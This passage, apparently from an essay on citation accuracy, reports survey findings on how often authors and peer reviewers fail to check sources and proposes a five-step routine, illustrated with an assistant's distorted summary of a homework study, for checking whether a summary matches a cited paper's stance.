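More than four in ten respondents say they don't always check. The true share is probably higher, since Xu and colleagues warn that people tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, and those who care about citations may have been more willing to answer. Medical auditors find an error in about one citing statement in six, which would be surprising if most authors carefully checked every claim. Medicine may differ from computer science, however.

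Authors may also check a claim without reading the whole paper. When they can't get the full text, 45% of respondents at least sometimes cite a paper based on its abstract or title. Among those who use AI tools, 17% had cited a paper that a tool suggested without reading all of it. An author who compares a claim only with the abstract could truthfully report checking "every single time" and still miss a limitation stated later in the paper.

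Peer review is unlikely to make up for this. Only 7 of the 30 reviewers in the survey said they check the reference list carefully. Asked what they look for, they mentioned missing work, wrong details, papers that don't exist and excessive self-citation. No one was recorded as checking whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. Checking references also takes a lot of work. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to examine 2,530 suspicious references, and they checked only whether the references were valid, without comparing any claims with the papers.

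### A routine for checking one citation

A reader who does want to check a citation needs a procedure that looks for stance and not only for matching facts. The one below follows from the definitions of the five errors. It is a proposal, not a tested remedy. Suppose an assistant has written:

> Pell shows that daily homework raises marks by teaching discipline, and that it helps secondary pupils a little.

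| Step | What Pell's paper contains | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the author's conclusion | She sees no case for daily homework below the age of eleven and thinks it may help older pupils a little | Write this down before going back to the assistant's sentence |
| 2. Find whose view each sentence reports | The claims about marks and discipline belong to "most head teachers" | Remove "by teaching discipline" |
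| 3. Compare direction | Primary pupils with daily homework did no better than those without | Replace "raises marks" with her actual finding |
| 4. Compare certainty | "May help a little", from a small sample | Change "helps" to "may help" and mention the sample |
| 5. Compare scope | Eleven primary schools, and a conclusion about children under eleven | State both limits |

The corrected version might read, "In the eleven primary schools Pell followed, pupils with daily homework did no better in tests than pupils with none, and she sees no case for it before age eleven. She thinks it may help secondary pupils a little, but her sample of them was small."

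The order of the steps matters. Most automated checkers start from the summary and so miss any conclusion it omits. A reader who starts with the source writes down its conclusion first, and so notices at once that "Pell studied daily homework and test results in primary schools" leaves it out. The reader has to identify whose view a passage reports before comparing direction. Otherwise the reader may find the head teachers' belief, see that it agrees with the assistant and stop. The reader compares certainty after direction because two opposite claims can be equally firm.

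The first step is hardest when the author is undecided or writes at length on both sides. The last section of the paper is usually the best place to look, then any sentence where the author says "we argue" or "I conclude". If the author takes no position on the claim in either place, the reader should record "undecided" and reject any summary that assigns a side. In the second step, the reader of a review article also has to separate the reviewer's judgement from the findings of the studies reviewed.

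A language model could carry out the same steps, preferably by answering a separate question for each. In Zyskind's experiment, models gave vague or exaggerated accounts of earlier papers but usually answered correctly when asked a direct yes-or-no question. A model may therefore give a better answer to "Does Pell believe that daily homework raises marks in primary school?" than to "Is this summary accurate?" To test this, researchers could take papers whose positions people have already labelled, insert errors into summaries of them, and count how many errors each kind of question uncovers.
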